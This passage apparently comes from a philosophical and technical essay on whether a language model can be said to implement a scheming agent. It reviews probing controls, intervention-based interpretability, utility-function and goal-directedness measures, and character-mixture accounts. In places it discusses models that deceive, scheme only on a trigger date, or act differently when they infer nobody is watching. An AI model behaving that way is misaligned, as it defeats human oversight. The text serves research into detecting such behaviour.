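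Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

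| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good when judged by real tags alone. But the probe with a large hidden layer learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 percent accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang also point out that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Sutter and colleagues later relied on the same property of activations in their proof.

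To run such a control on Crane, we could randomly label half the characters in a set of stories as schemers and train the same kind of map on these labels. If the map found the random schemers as easily as the real ones, the results would depend mostly on the map's ability to fit labels rather than on the network. The untrained-network baseline also rules out the schemer that we read into a transformer with random weights, and the reversible networks that Sutter and colleagues could fit to untrained models.

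Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, can also fail this baseline. Researchers often use automatic scores to judge how easily a person could interpret these features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings the scores were similar for trained Pythia models and for versions with random weights.

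Controls can also mislead us. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe was 74.48 percent accurate on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests showed the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

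*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy in the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words, which isn't much like the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, so that a probe scores lower if it needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy.

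Untrained networks aren't a perfect baseline either, because their architecture already provides some useful structure. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, note that untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. If we subtract the untrained network's score from the trained one's, we may also subtract real structure that comes from the architecture.

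These problems seem manageable if the control tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

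*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes a property. Even if this is right, high selectivity only supports a claim about what the network represents. A network could encode that Crane is a schemer without using that information to produce his lines.

### New inputs

Geiger and colleagues mainly emphasise generalisation, the requirement that a map fitted to some inputs also work on others. They give several reasons. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to predict the rest. We may also want to know what it will do after further training. Finally, tasks such as summarising a text have no precise boundaries, so no list of examples fully defines them.

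They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, either matching or differing. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the same method to work for a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, whatever we took to represent "same" represents, at best, sameness within a narrower domain.

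There is some evidence that this works for language models. Huang and others found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task. For instance, a model that can determine whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers may fail when the price is in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues say that the models got the answer right roughly when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. They also cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as algorithms gradually replace memorised answers in their hidden layers.

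Requiring a map to generalise excludes maps that have memorised the examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new names, the alignment with the untrained model disappeared. The requirement doesn't exclude the map in their proof, which already covers every possible text.

Requiring a mapping to work on new inputs can also be too strict. Suppose a model schemes only when the text mentions a particular date. A mapping that finds the model's goal in those texts might find nothing in any others, because the mechanism behind the scheming isn't running there. We would be wrong to conclude that the mechanism doesn't exist. To decide which new inputs count, we need some idea of when the agent is supposed to be active.

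### Use by the network's own later layers

A network's later layers might not use a variable that we can read from earlier layers. Many philosophers therefore require that a system use a state for it to count as a representation. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions from Harding: an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the state can be wrong about the property.

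Intervening on a variable seems to be a good test of whether a network uses it, because changing an unused variable shouldn't change the output. In 2023, Makelov and others argued that this test can produce an illusion. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises their worry, an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the network normally works.

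A small invented example shows how this can happen even with a linear map. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, $u$ and $d$. The first is 1 if Crane wants to inherit and −1 if he wants to serve, but the later layers ignore it and get his goal from somewhere else. The second is 0 for every normal text, but if someone sets it to 1, the later layers write the lie. We choose a map with coordinates $u + d$ and $u - d$, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale, and label $u + d$ Crane's goal.

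| Text | $u$ | $d$ | $u + d$ | $u - d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane wants to serve | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | truth |
| Crane wants to inherit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | lie |
| First text, with $u + d$ from the second | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | lie |

The swap produces the lie, as it would if $u + d$ really were Crane's goal. But $u$ has no effect on anything, and $d$ never changes unless we interfere. The map uses the information in $u$ to change $d$.

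To prevent this, we could require that the later layers respond to the variable in normal runs, and that our interventions produce activations like those the network produces by itself. The last row of the table fails both requirements. The map in the proof of Theorem 1 fails too, since it translates most swaps into patterns the network never produces.

One argument in Wu and others' 2024 reply, according to Méloux and colleagues, was that explanations found by distributed alignment search are useful because they still let us predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side says what it wants from an explanation. That seems right but incomplete. Someone who wants to stop a model from writing Crane's lie may not care whether the switch was dormant, but the switch is not evidence that the network was running a schemer before anyone intervened.

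Strictly requiring that a mechanism be in use would also exclude real mechanisms that are rarely active. A smoke alarm's circuit can detect smoke even if the alarm never sounds. A pathway that is dormant in all our test texts could control the model's behaviour when its input suggests that nobody is watching. It would therefore be better to ask whether some realistic input activates the pathway than whether it was active in our sample.

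### Physical similarity, purpose and training

The remaining proposals appeal to facts about the system that don't depend on the map. Godfrey-Smith, whose account Shagrir discusses, wants the physical states that share a label to be physically similar. This excludes Putnam's state A, which combined whatever conditions the rock was in during the first and third minutes. Godfrey-Smith also wants each component of the computation to correspond to an independent part of the system.

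Computers are a problem for this similarity rule because they often store the same thing in physically different ways. A program treats a file as the same whether it is stored magnetically on a disk or as electrical charges in a memory chip. In a neural network, the distance between two activation patterns is not a good measure of similarity on its own, because a small difference in one direction may affect the network's output more than a large difference in another.

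Scheutz would take the grouping of states from an established theory such as circuit theory. Shagrir thinks this is fine for computer scientists, who can choose a theory that suits a machine's purpose, but it doesn't help people who want to explain minds in terms of computation. If they describe humans with one theory and rocks with another because humans have minds, their argument is circular. We should likewise not choose a description of a network because we already suspect that it is scheming.

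Gualtiero Piccinini suggested in 2008 that we look at what the computing mechanism is connected to, such as a computer's keyboard and display or a brain's sense organs and muscles. Take the gate that works as an AND gate if a 1 means more than 5 volts, and as an OR gate if a 1 means more than 2.5. If its output moves a robot's arm whenever it exceeds 2.5 volts, we have a reason to call it an OR gate. Shagrir replies that the arm might move slowly between 2.5 and 5 volts and fast above 5. We could then count either any movement or only fast movement as a 1, so the gate could again be read as either OR or AND. The proposal helps even less with language models, because the schemer and the loyal butler are connected to exactly the same text.

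Nicholas Shea connects representation with learning. According to Geiger and colleagues, he argued in 2007 that we should credit a network with representations only if they play a pivotal role in how it generalises. This excludes buckets and untrained networks, which haven't learned anything. An account based on learning or purpose can also help us identify a network's mistakes. Suppose a network detects whether two objects are the same but wrongly classifies one pair as the same. We could say that it misrepresents this pair, or equally that it correctly represents a stranger property, "the same, or else this particular pair". If learning tends to correct such errors, that favours the first description.

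This approach has trouble with by-products of training. Training rewards a base model for predicting text, but some of the mechanisms inside it may not have helped with that. A schemer's computation that emerged by accident would still produce lies. Likewise, if random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two networks would process every input in the same way, and it would be odd to say that only one was running the algorithm.

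### Keeping the loose definition

Geiger and colleagues would instead keep the permissive definition they were inclined to accept for the copying circuit, and add that many true claims about implementation explain very little.

Their case is reasonable. They understand causal explanation in terms of control and what would have happened if things had been different, and a map that passes every intervention test provides both. It also lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They suggest reading the theorem of Sutter and colleagues positively, as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm, at least in principle. Restrictions based on what is natural would need a justification other than control, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. The counterexamples above support that expectation,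 since no single restriction worked in every case.

The disadvantage is that "this network implements a schemer" becomes true of almost every network that writes Crane's line. But people who say it with alarm usually mean that the schemer's goal and belief explain what the network writes and will help us predict what it writes next. Geiger and colleagues would test this claim much as their opponents would. They write that an algorithm will be a good guide to new behaviour if its variables are "native to how the system works", which depends on the network as well as on our interests. So the two sides disagree mostly about which word to restrict. In practice, it matters that someone who reports an agent in a network says which maps they permitted.

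### Several readings can survive

Restrictions on the mapping may still leave more than one answer. Shagrir's gates use one physical quantity, voltage, and each reading needs only a threshold. No state is defined by an arbitrary list of voltages, so Shagrir can accept Godfrey-Smith's condition and still have a gate that is both AND and OR.

He describes a second type of gate, which emits more than 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5, less than 2.5 if at least one input is below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. This is an AND gate whether we set the threshold at 2.5 or 5 volts. If we connect four gates in a row, alternating this type with the AND/OR type, the row implements two computations at once, a series of four AND operations under the higher threshold and AND, OR, AND, OR under the lower one.

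The second type of gate can run the same computation twice in different states. If both inputs are 3 volts, the output might also be 3 volts, which counts as two 0s giving a 0 under one threshold and two 1s giving a 1 under the other. Shagrir suggests that if a large machine made of such gates had two minds, one might see a red ball and the other a blue one, though he admits that he has no proof for automata that complex. The two readings don't contradict each other, because both simplify a description of the gate with three voltage levels, and someone who knew that description could derive both.

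Méloux and colleagues used two methods to look for multiple explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The first search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. Each neuron in a circuit can be interpreted as a logic gate by dividing its activations into ranges that stand for 0 and 1. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of this kind, for a total of 45,543. The second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables under interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, not counting any match that was part of a larger one.

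As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

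These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, when a network might do the same thing twice. But the two candidate algorithms really are different, and both passed. The restrictions discussed above would help less here than one might hope, because the networks were already trained and the interpretations already relied on ranges of a neuron's activation rather than on elaborate maps. The only inputs are four combinations of 0s and 1s, so there are also hardly any new cases to generalise to. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an explanation.

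### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

XOR is a very simple task, and a harder one might allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a theorem along these lines. Their idea, which they call contravariance, is that the harder the task, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it. They call two networks, A and B, weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns A's activations into B's, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

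The theorem covers two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. It concerns the units that the task uses, which means, for a common type called a ReLU, that the unit switches on for some inputs and off for others, and that the next layer responds to it. Every used unit in A must then match a unit in B. If A solves the task with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the share of A's units that match is at least

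$$\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task so well. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80 percent must match. In an easy task that requires 5, the theorem guarantees only 5 percent.

A ReLU outputs 0 for negative values and copies positive ones, so its graph has a kink at zero. The proof for ReLUs relies on this kink, which a linear map with a shift can't remove. If the two networks match both before and after the kinks, the kinks must line up. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two minimal networks for a hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are aligned at all earlier layers.

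The theorem gives a reason to think that the individual units of some networks are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so we might prefer maps that respect them. But it applies only to minimal networks made of simple layers, without a transformer's attention steps, and language models are probably far from minimal. It also assumes some alignment to begin with.

More importantly, Yamins and Nayebi compare one network with another, not a network with an algorithm. Two identical copies of the XOR network are as strongly aligned as possible, but each still has the same 159 matches with the two algorithms. Likewise, if hard training made all good language models alike inside, a discovery about Crane in one model would probably carry over to the next. But we would still have to find out whether the variables the models share are his goal and belief, or only a record of how butlers in such stories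 behave.

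## Why goals and characters can be attributed to almost anything

Even if everyone agreed on which mappings to permit, and we could say exactly which computation a network runs, we would still have to decide whether that computation is an agent. The word "agent" is also loosely defined. If an agent is something that acts to get what it wants, then a rock and an untrained transformer both qualify, because we can find a desire that fits whatever a system does. Characters have a similar problem, because we can describe any language model as a blend of characters in many different ways.

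### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. An agent chooses the actions that maximize this number on average. This description depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. The most permissive choice is a whole history $h$, the complete record of what the system observed and did.

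Take any system whose next action depends only on its history so far, and write $\pi$ for the rule that gives this action. This rule is the system's policy. Now define

$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system always follows $\pi$, so its history always scores 1, the highest possible score. It therefore maximises $u_\pi$ in any environment. If a system acts at random, we can assign a score of 1 to every history it might produce, and the same argument works.

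Suppose an untrained transformer always writes its most likely token, and its output begins "gravel ize Tuesday". The network perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to writing exactly that output, just as a rock perfectly maximises one that assigns the highest value to lying still.

The argument starts from a true description of what the system does and uses no alignment map, so restricting alignment maps doesn't block it. Testing new inputs doesn't block it either, because $\pi$ covers every input the system could receive.

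Requiring a system to contain its utility function and consult it before acting would not exclude even an untrained language model. Any language model computes a score for every token, and if we always take the token with the highest score, the model literally acts on the highest number it has computed. The requirement would also exclude some systems that we would like to describe in terms of goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level by reacting to the position, without searching through future moves, yet the easiest way to describe it is that it wants to win.

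Another remedy is to let utility depend only on how things end up. Suppose Crane pays a pound to exchange his port for sherry, another to exchange the sherry for claret, and a third to exchange the claret for port. He now has the port he started with and three pounds less. If utility depends only on his final possessions, and more money is better, he can't have been maximising it. If utility can depend on the whole history, he may have wanted to make those three exchanges in that order. Restricting utility to outcomes gives goals some content, but it is too strict for people, who often care how they got something and not only whether they have it. For example, a butler who would accept an inheritance but not steal one has a preference about histories.

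### Goals that shorten a description

The utility function $u_\pi$ is suspicious because it just restates the system's behaviour as what the system wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to make this suspicion precise. He argues that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when this helps us predict what it will do, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asks when the pattern we find in this way is really there.

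Dennett's main example is a set of pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which formed five black bars, but it also added random errors. We can transmit such a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or we can send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for the exceptions and a few more for the rule. With enough errors, the list of exceptions becomes so long that using the rule no longer saves any bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than going through it dot by dot, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

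Attributing goals can save bits in the same way. Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves. If a player has 30 legal moves, this leaves three plausible ones, so we need under two bits to identify the move instead of about five. The function $u_\pi$ saves nothing, because we have to write down all of $\pi$ to state it.

A description in terms of goals can be very short even when there is no agent. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and its path between two points is the one that takes the least time. The description "light wants to arrive as soon as possible" therefore predicts the path between any two points, and is far shorter than a list of paths. The pattern is real by Dennett's criterion, but if that were enough for having a goal, light would have one.

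The criterion also allows several real patterns in the same data. If a model writes twenty pages of Crane's conversation, "a schemer who hides his plans" and "a loyal butler who is hard of hearing" may both compress the text. We could prefer the shorter description, but its length depends on the language we write it in. The choice of language hardly matters for a very long text, because translating between languages adds only a fixed length to the description. In a short conversation, that added length can be larger than the difference in length between the two descriptions.

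*Really Real Patterns* (2022) replaces Dennett's criterion with one based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. It argues that a short program can do this when the pattern is well instantiated. The philosopher Manolo Martínez derives a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. Requiring short interpretations gives us a reason to reject Putnam's arbitrary lists of states, but it doesn't exclude the interpretation of light as wanting to arrive early, because that interpretation is short.

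### Comparing agents with devices

Light looks less like an agent once we notice that a rule about angles, Snell's law, predicts the same path in about as many words. Orseau and colleagues build this comparison into their definition. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a utility function and usually picks the best action for it. Each kind of description comes with a range of candidates. Write $M_d$ for the probability that the devices, averaged over all candidates, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ for the same average over the agents. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

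$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents' goal is to reach one of the balloons. The devices' moves depend on what is in front of them and on their last move. The scores below are negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so a lower score means a better prediction.

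| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, at 92% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (agents keep one goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| The same path (agents may change goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |

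The difference of 6.85 in the second row means that the agents make the path about 940 times as likely as the devices do. These results agree well with common sense. But the last two rows describe the same path and differ only in the list of candidate agents. If the agents must stick to one goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If they may occasionally change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent.

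Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to an observer's background knowledge. If we try to avoid this by including every candidate that a computer could run and giving shorter programs more weight, the devices include a program that can imitate any agent once given the agent's goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of this program to the description, so evidence can't raise the odds in favour of an agent beyond a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but find the opposite problem, that "everything may look like an agent", because the penalty counts every step a device computes but not an agent's planning. They suggest compensating by giving goals a lower starting probability, for instance by counting the length of each goal twice.

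A language model raises the same difficulty. If the only device description we consider is a list of billions of weights, then "it wants to be helpful" is far shorter, and the model counts as an agent. If we also consider the device description "it continues the text as a person would", the two are much closer in length.

### Would the system have adapted?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison looks only at what a system actually does. They imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No rock could stop the water better, so we might describe it as trying to stop the water. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size. They therefore propose calling a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

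They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, and let it find this out over many trials. Setting off to the left now gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left, whereas a clockwork mouse will keep going right. To run the test on another system, we change how its actions lead to results, make sure the system has a way to learn of the change, and see whether its policy changes.

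This test is the most convincing of the four remedies because it depends on a link between goal and action, which $u_\pi$ lacks. A system that "wants" to do exactly what it does has no reason to adapt. But the test gives odd results for systems that someone else has already adapted. If we altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent on its own, but that it forms one together with its designers, who would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They reach a similar conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes. By this test, a finished program could play superb chess or pursue a harmful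 goal without being an agent.

Language models fall between these cases. Their weights are fixed, but we can describe a change to them in the prompt. If the story mentions that a storm has brought down the telephone wires, the model will probably have Crane invent a telegram from the solicitor instead of a call. Crane seems to pass the test, because he has adapted his lie to the new circumstances. But a novelist would make the same change without sharing Crane's goal, and so would a network that merely predicts what cunning butlers tend to say. Passing the test shows that the text depicts an agent who adapts, but not that the network implements him.

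The result of the test can also depend on how we label the variables. Kenton and colleagues divide the variables of a causal model into ordinary ones, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. They describe essentially the same mouse with and without these labels, and Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the labelled version.

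Even so, the definition is still used. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases "functional agency" on it, a kind of agency that depends on what a system does rather than on what it experiences. It also notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues that function. They don't want to assume that it pursues it perfectly, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. If $\pi'$ ranges over these policies, and the system makes a single decision $D$ among $n$ options after observing $S$, its score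 is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness. The score is the improvement over guessing at random, added up across decisions if there are several.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best of the predicting policies also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its average log probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, while guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. So does any mouse whose choice has no effect on the cheese. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores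 0.69, since we can predict it equally well.)

If we don't know a system's goal, we can choose the variables it might involve and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. The result depends heavily on which variables we choose. If we choose the system's own actions, $u_\pi$ is one of these utility functions, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us very little. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained transformer that always writes its most likely token gets the maximum score of $6 \times \log 50{,}000 \approx 64.9$ for six tokens of gibberish.

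Their solution is to measure only the effects of the system's actions. This works for the mouse because the cheese isn't part of the mouse. It could also work for a chatbot that edits files or buys tickets, since the files and tickets exist outside the model. But when a model writes a story about Crane, it writes both his lie and the consequences. Whether Lord Ashby signs the will is also part of the text the model writes, so a score for Crane's goal is again a score for the model's own output.

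The method can also find the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a small grid with a cliff along the top row and four goal squares that each earned a reward when entered. The policy scored 18.9 on the reward they had set, but about 35 on a better-fitting utility function found by a small neural network. Because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, it looked as if its goal was to reach those squares in particular. We would have to block them to discover that any of the four would do.

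MacDermott and colleagues recognise this kind of limitation. Their score depends on the situations a system normally meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, and they hope to define utility functions over a network's hidden states. Examining hidden states might distinguish a system that has a goal from one that only behaves as if it does, but researchers would again have to decide which functions of those states to permit.

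### A language model as a mixture of characters

People who say that a model simulates characters can avoid attributing a goal to the network as a whole. They attribute goals to the characters, and describe the model as uncertain about which character is writing. In the discussion of the essay about what algorithms are really doing, Nardo put this into a formula. Let $\mu$ be the model, $S$ a set of characters, $P(s)$ the weight of character $s$ before any text appears, and $\mu_s$ the probabilities that this character would give to texts. Then

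$$\mu(t_{k+1} \mid t_1 \ldots t_k) = \frac{1}{P(t_1 \ldots t_k)} \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\, \mu_s(t_1 \ldots t_k)\, \mu_s(t_{k+1} \mid t_1 \ldots t_k)$$

Here $P(t_1 \ldots t_k)$ is the total probability of the text so far, which makes the weights add up to one. The model adjusts each character's weight by Bayes' rule, according to how well that character explains the text so far, and uses these weights to average the characters' predictions for the next token. A reader asked what the claim is, beyond the fact that we can factorise a probability distribution this way. It might be about the inside of the network, the process that produced the training text, or the world in general.

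The question is a good one, because the formula on its own rules out nothing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.6. We could say that it is equally likely to be playing a character who says "yes" 90 percent of the time and one who does so 30 percent of the time, since

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

Or we could give a weight of 0.6 to a character who always says "yes" and 0.4 to one who always says "no". A single answer can't distinguish these descriptions, but a second question can. If the first answer was "yes", the weight of the 90 percent character rises to $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$, and the probability of another "yes" becomes

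$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

It becomes 1 with the characters who never vary. So it seems we could find out which characters the model contains by asking more questions.

Unfortunately, we can also change the characters to fit the answers. If the second "yes" has probability 0.75, every row of this table except the last describes the model correctly.

| Characters | First "yes" | "Yes" after "yes" | "Yes" after "no" |
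|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with rates of 90% and 30% and equal weights | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Four, who each recite one pair of answers | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| One, who tends to repeat the previous answer | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| "Always yes" and "always no", with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The four reciters say "yes, yes", "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no", with weights 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25. After one "yes", only the first two remain possible, with weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The single character habitually answers with the probabilities in the table.

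Any language model can be described as a mixture of characters in two ways, for text of any length. We can say that the model simulates one character, namely itself. Or we can have one character for every possible text, who recites only that text, and give each a weight equal to the text's probability. This second description even reproduces Bayesian updating, since crossing out the characters whose text no longer fits changes the weights of the rest correctly. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, an essay that develops the mixture formula, calls this the preferred decomposition problem and concludes that the theory is so far "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

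The essay gives the example of a model that continues a story in which Alice tosses a coin 100 times. The natural description gives a weight of 0.9 to a fair coin and 0.05 each to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. But the same probabilities also fit one peculiar coin, or a mixture of about $10^{30}$ coins that each produce a fixed sequence. The essay also points out that each component of the mixture produces the whole text, including the narration and everyone's lines, so it is more like a small world in which Crane and Lord Ashby both live than a character.

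### What makes a mixture unique

Dennett's criterion rules out the reciters, because describing a model by one character per text is no shorter than listing the probabilities of all the texts. Dennett makes the same point about sending pictures by name. If every possible picture of 900 dots has its own name, each name takes 900 bits, as many as sending the dots. For ten yes-or-no answers, we would need 1,024 reciters, while we can describe the pair with rates of 90 and 30 percent using only two rates and a weight.

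Compression doesn't rule out the single character, because we can describe his habits with the same three numbers if we say he answers as if he were one of two people and didn't know which. To decide between one such person and two ordinary ones, we need to define "character".

One possible rule requires each character to say "yes" at a fixed rate, regardless of earlier answers. This excludes the character who repeats himself and every reciter whose answers vary. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that only one mixture fits an unlimited series of answers. If many conversations ran forever, the share of "yes" answers would settle at 90 percent in half of them and at 30 percent in the other half, so we could determine both the characters' rates and their weights in the mixture.

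With fewer answers, some freedom remains even under this rule. A mixture that gives a weight of 0.36 to "always yes" and 0.64 to a character with a rate of 37.5 percent also makes the first "yes" 0.6 likely and two in a row 0.45 likely. It differs only from the third answer onwards, where it gives three in a row a probability of about 0.394 instead of 0.378. For our pair, the probabilities of all series of four answers are enough. Write $r$ for a character's rate. Those probabilities determine the average of

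$$(r - 0.3)^2 (r - 0.9)^2$$

over the characters. This average is 0 for our pair, and since the expression is never negative, any other mixture with the same probabilities must also consist of rates of 0.3 and 0.9 alone. Mixtures with more characters can require longer series.

De Finetti's theorem also gives the condition under which such a mixture exists. The order of the answers must not affect their probability, so "yes, no, no" must be exactly as likely as "no, no, yes", and the same must hold for longer series. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition, because what a character says depends on what has already happened. A character who forgot each answer as soon as he gave it would be useless for describing Crane.

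If we let characters remember, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed. *Remarks 1–18* describes a villain called Waluigi who acts friendly until he drops the pretence, after which he is openly hostile for good. If he has a 10 percent chance of dropping it at each step, he gives every text exactly the same probability as a sincere friend who has a 10 percent chance at each step of turning hostile for good. However many conversations we sample, we can't tell whether the model is playing a deceiver who hasn't yet revealed himself or a friend who hasn't yet changed.

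The essay mentions a pragmatic option: choose whichever characters are most useful for understanding the model. If historians of the late Roman Republic can best predict how a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero will continue, we may say that the model is simulating Caesar and Cicero. The essay accepts that such experts would help but seeks a more objective answer. It predicts that a trained model has some special structure, missing from a randomly initialised one, that singles out the right characters. Until someone identifies that structure, the formula applies equally to trained and randomly initialised models.

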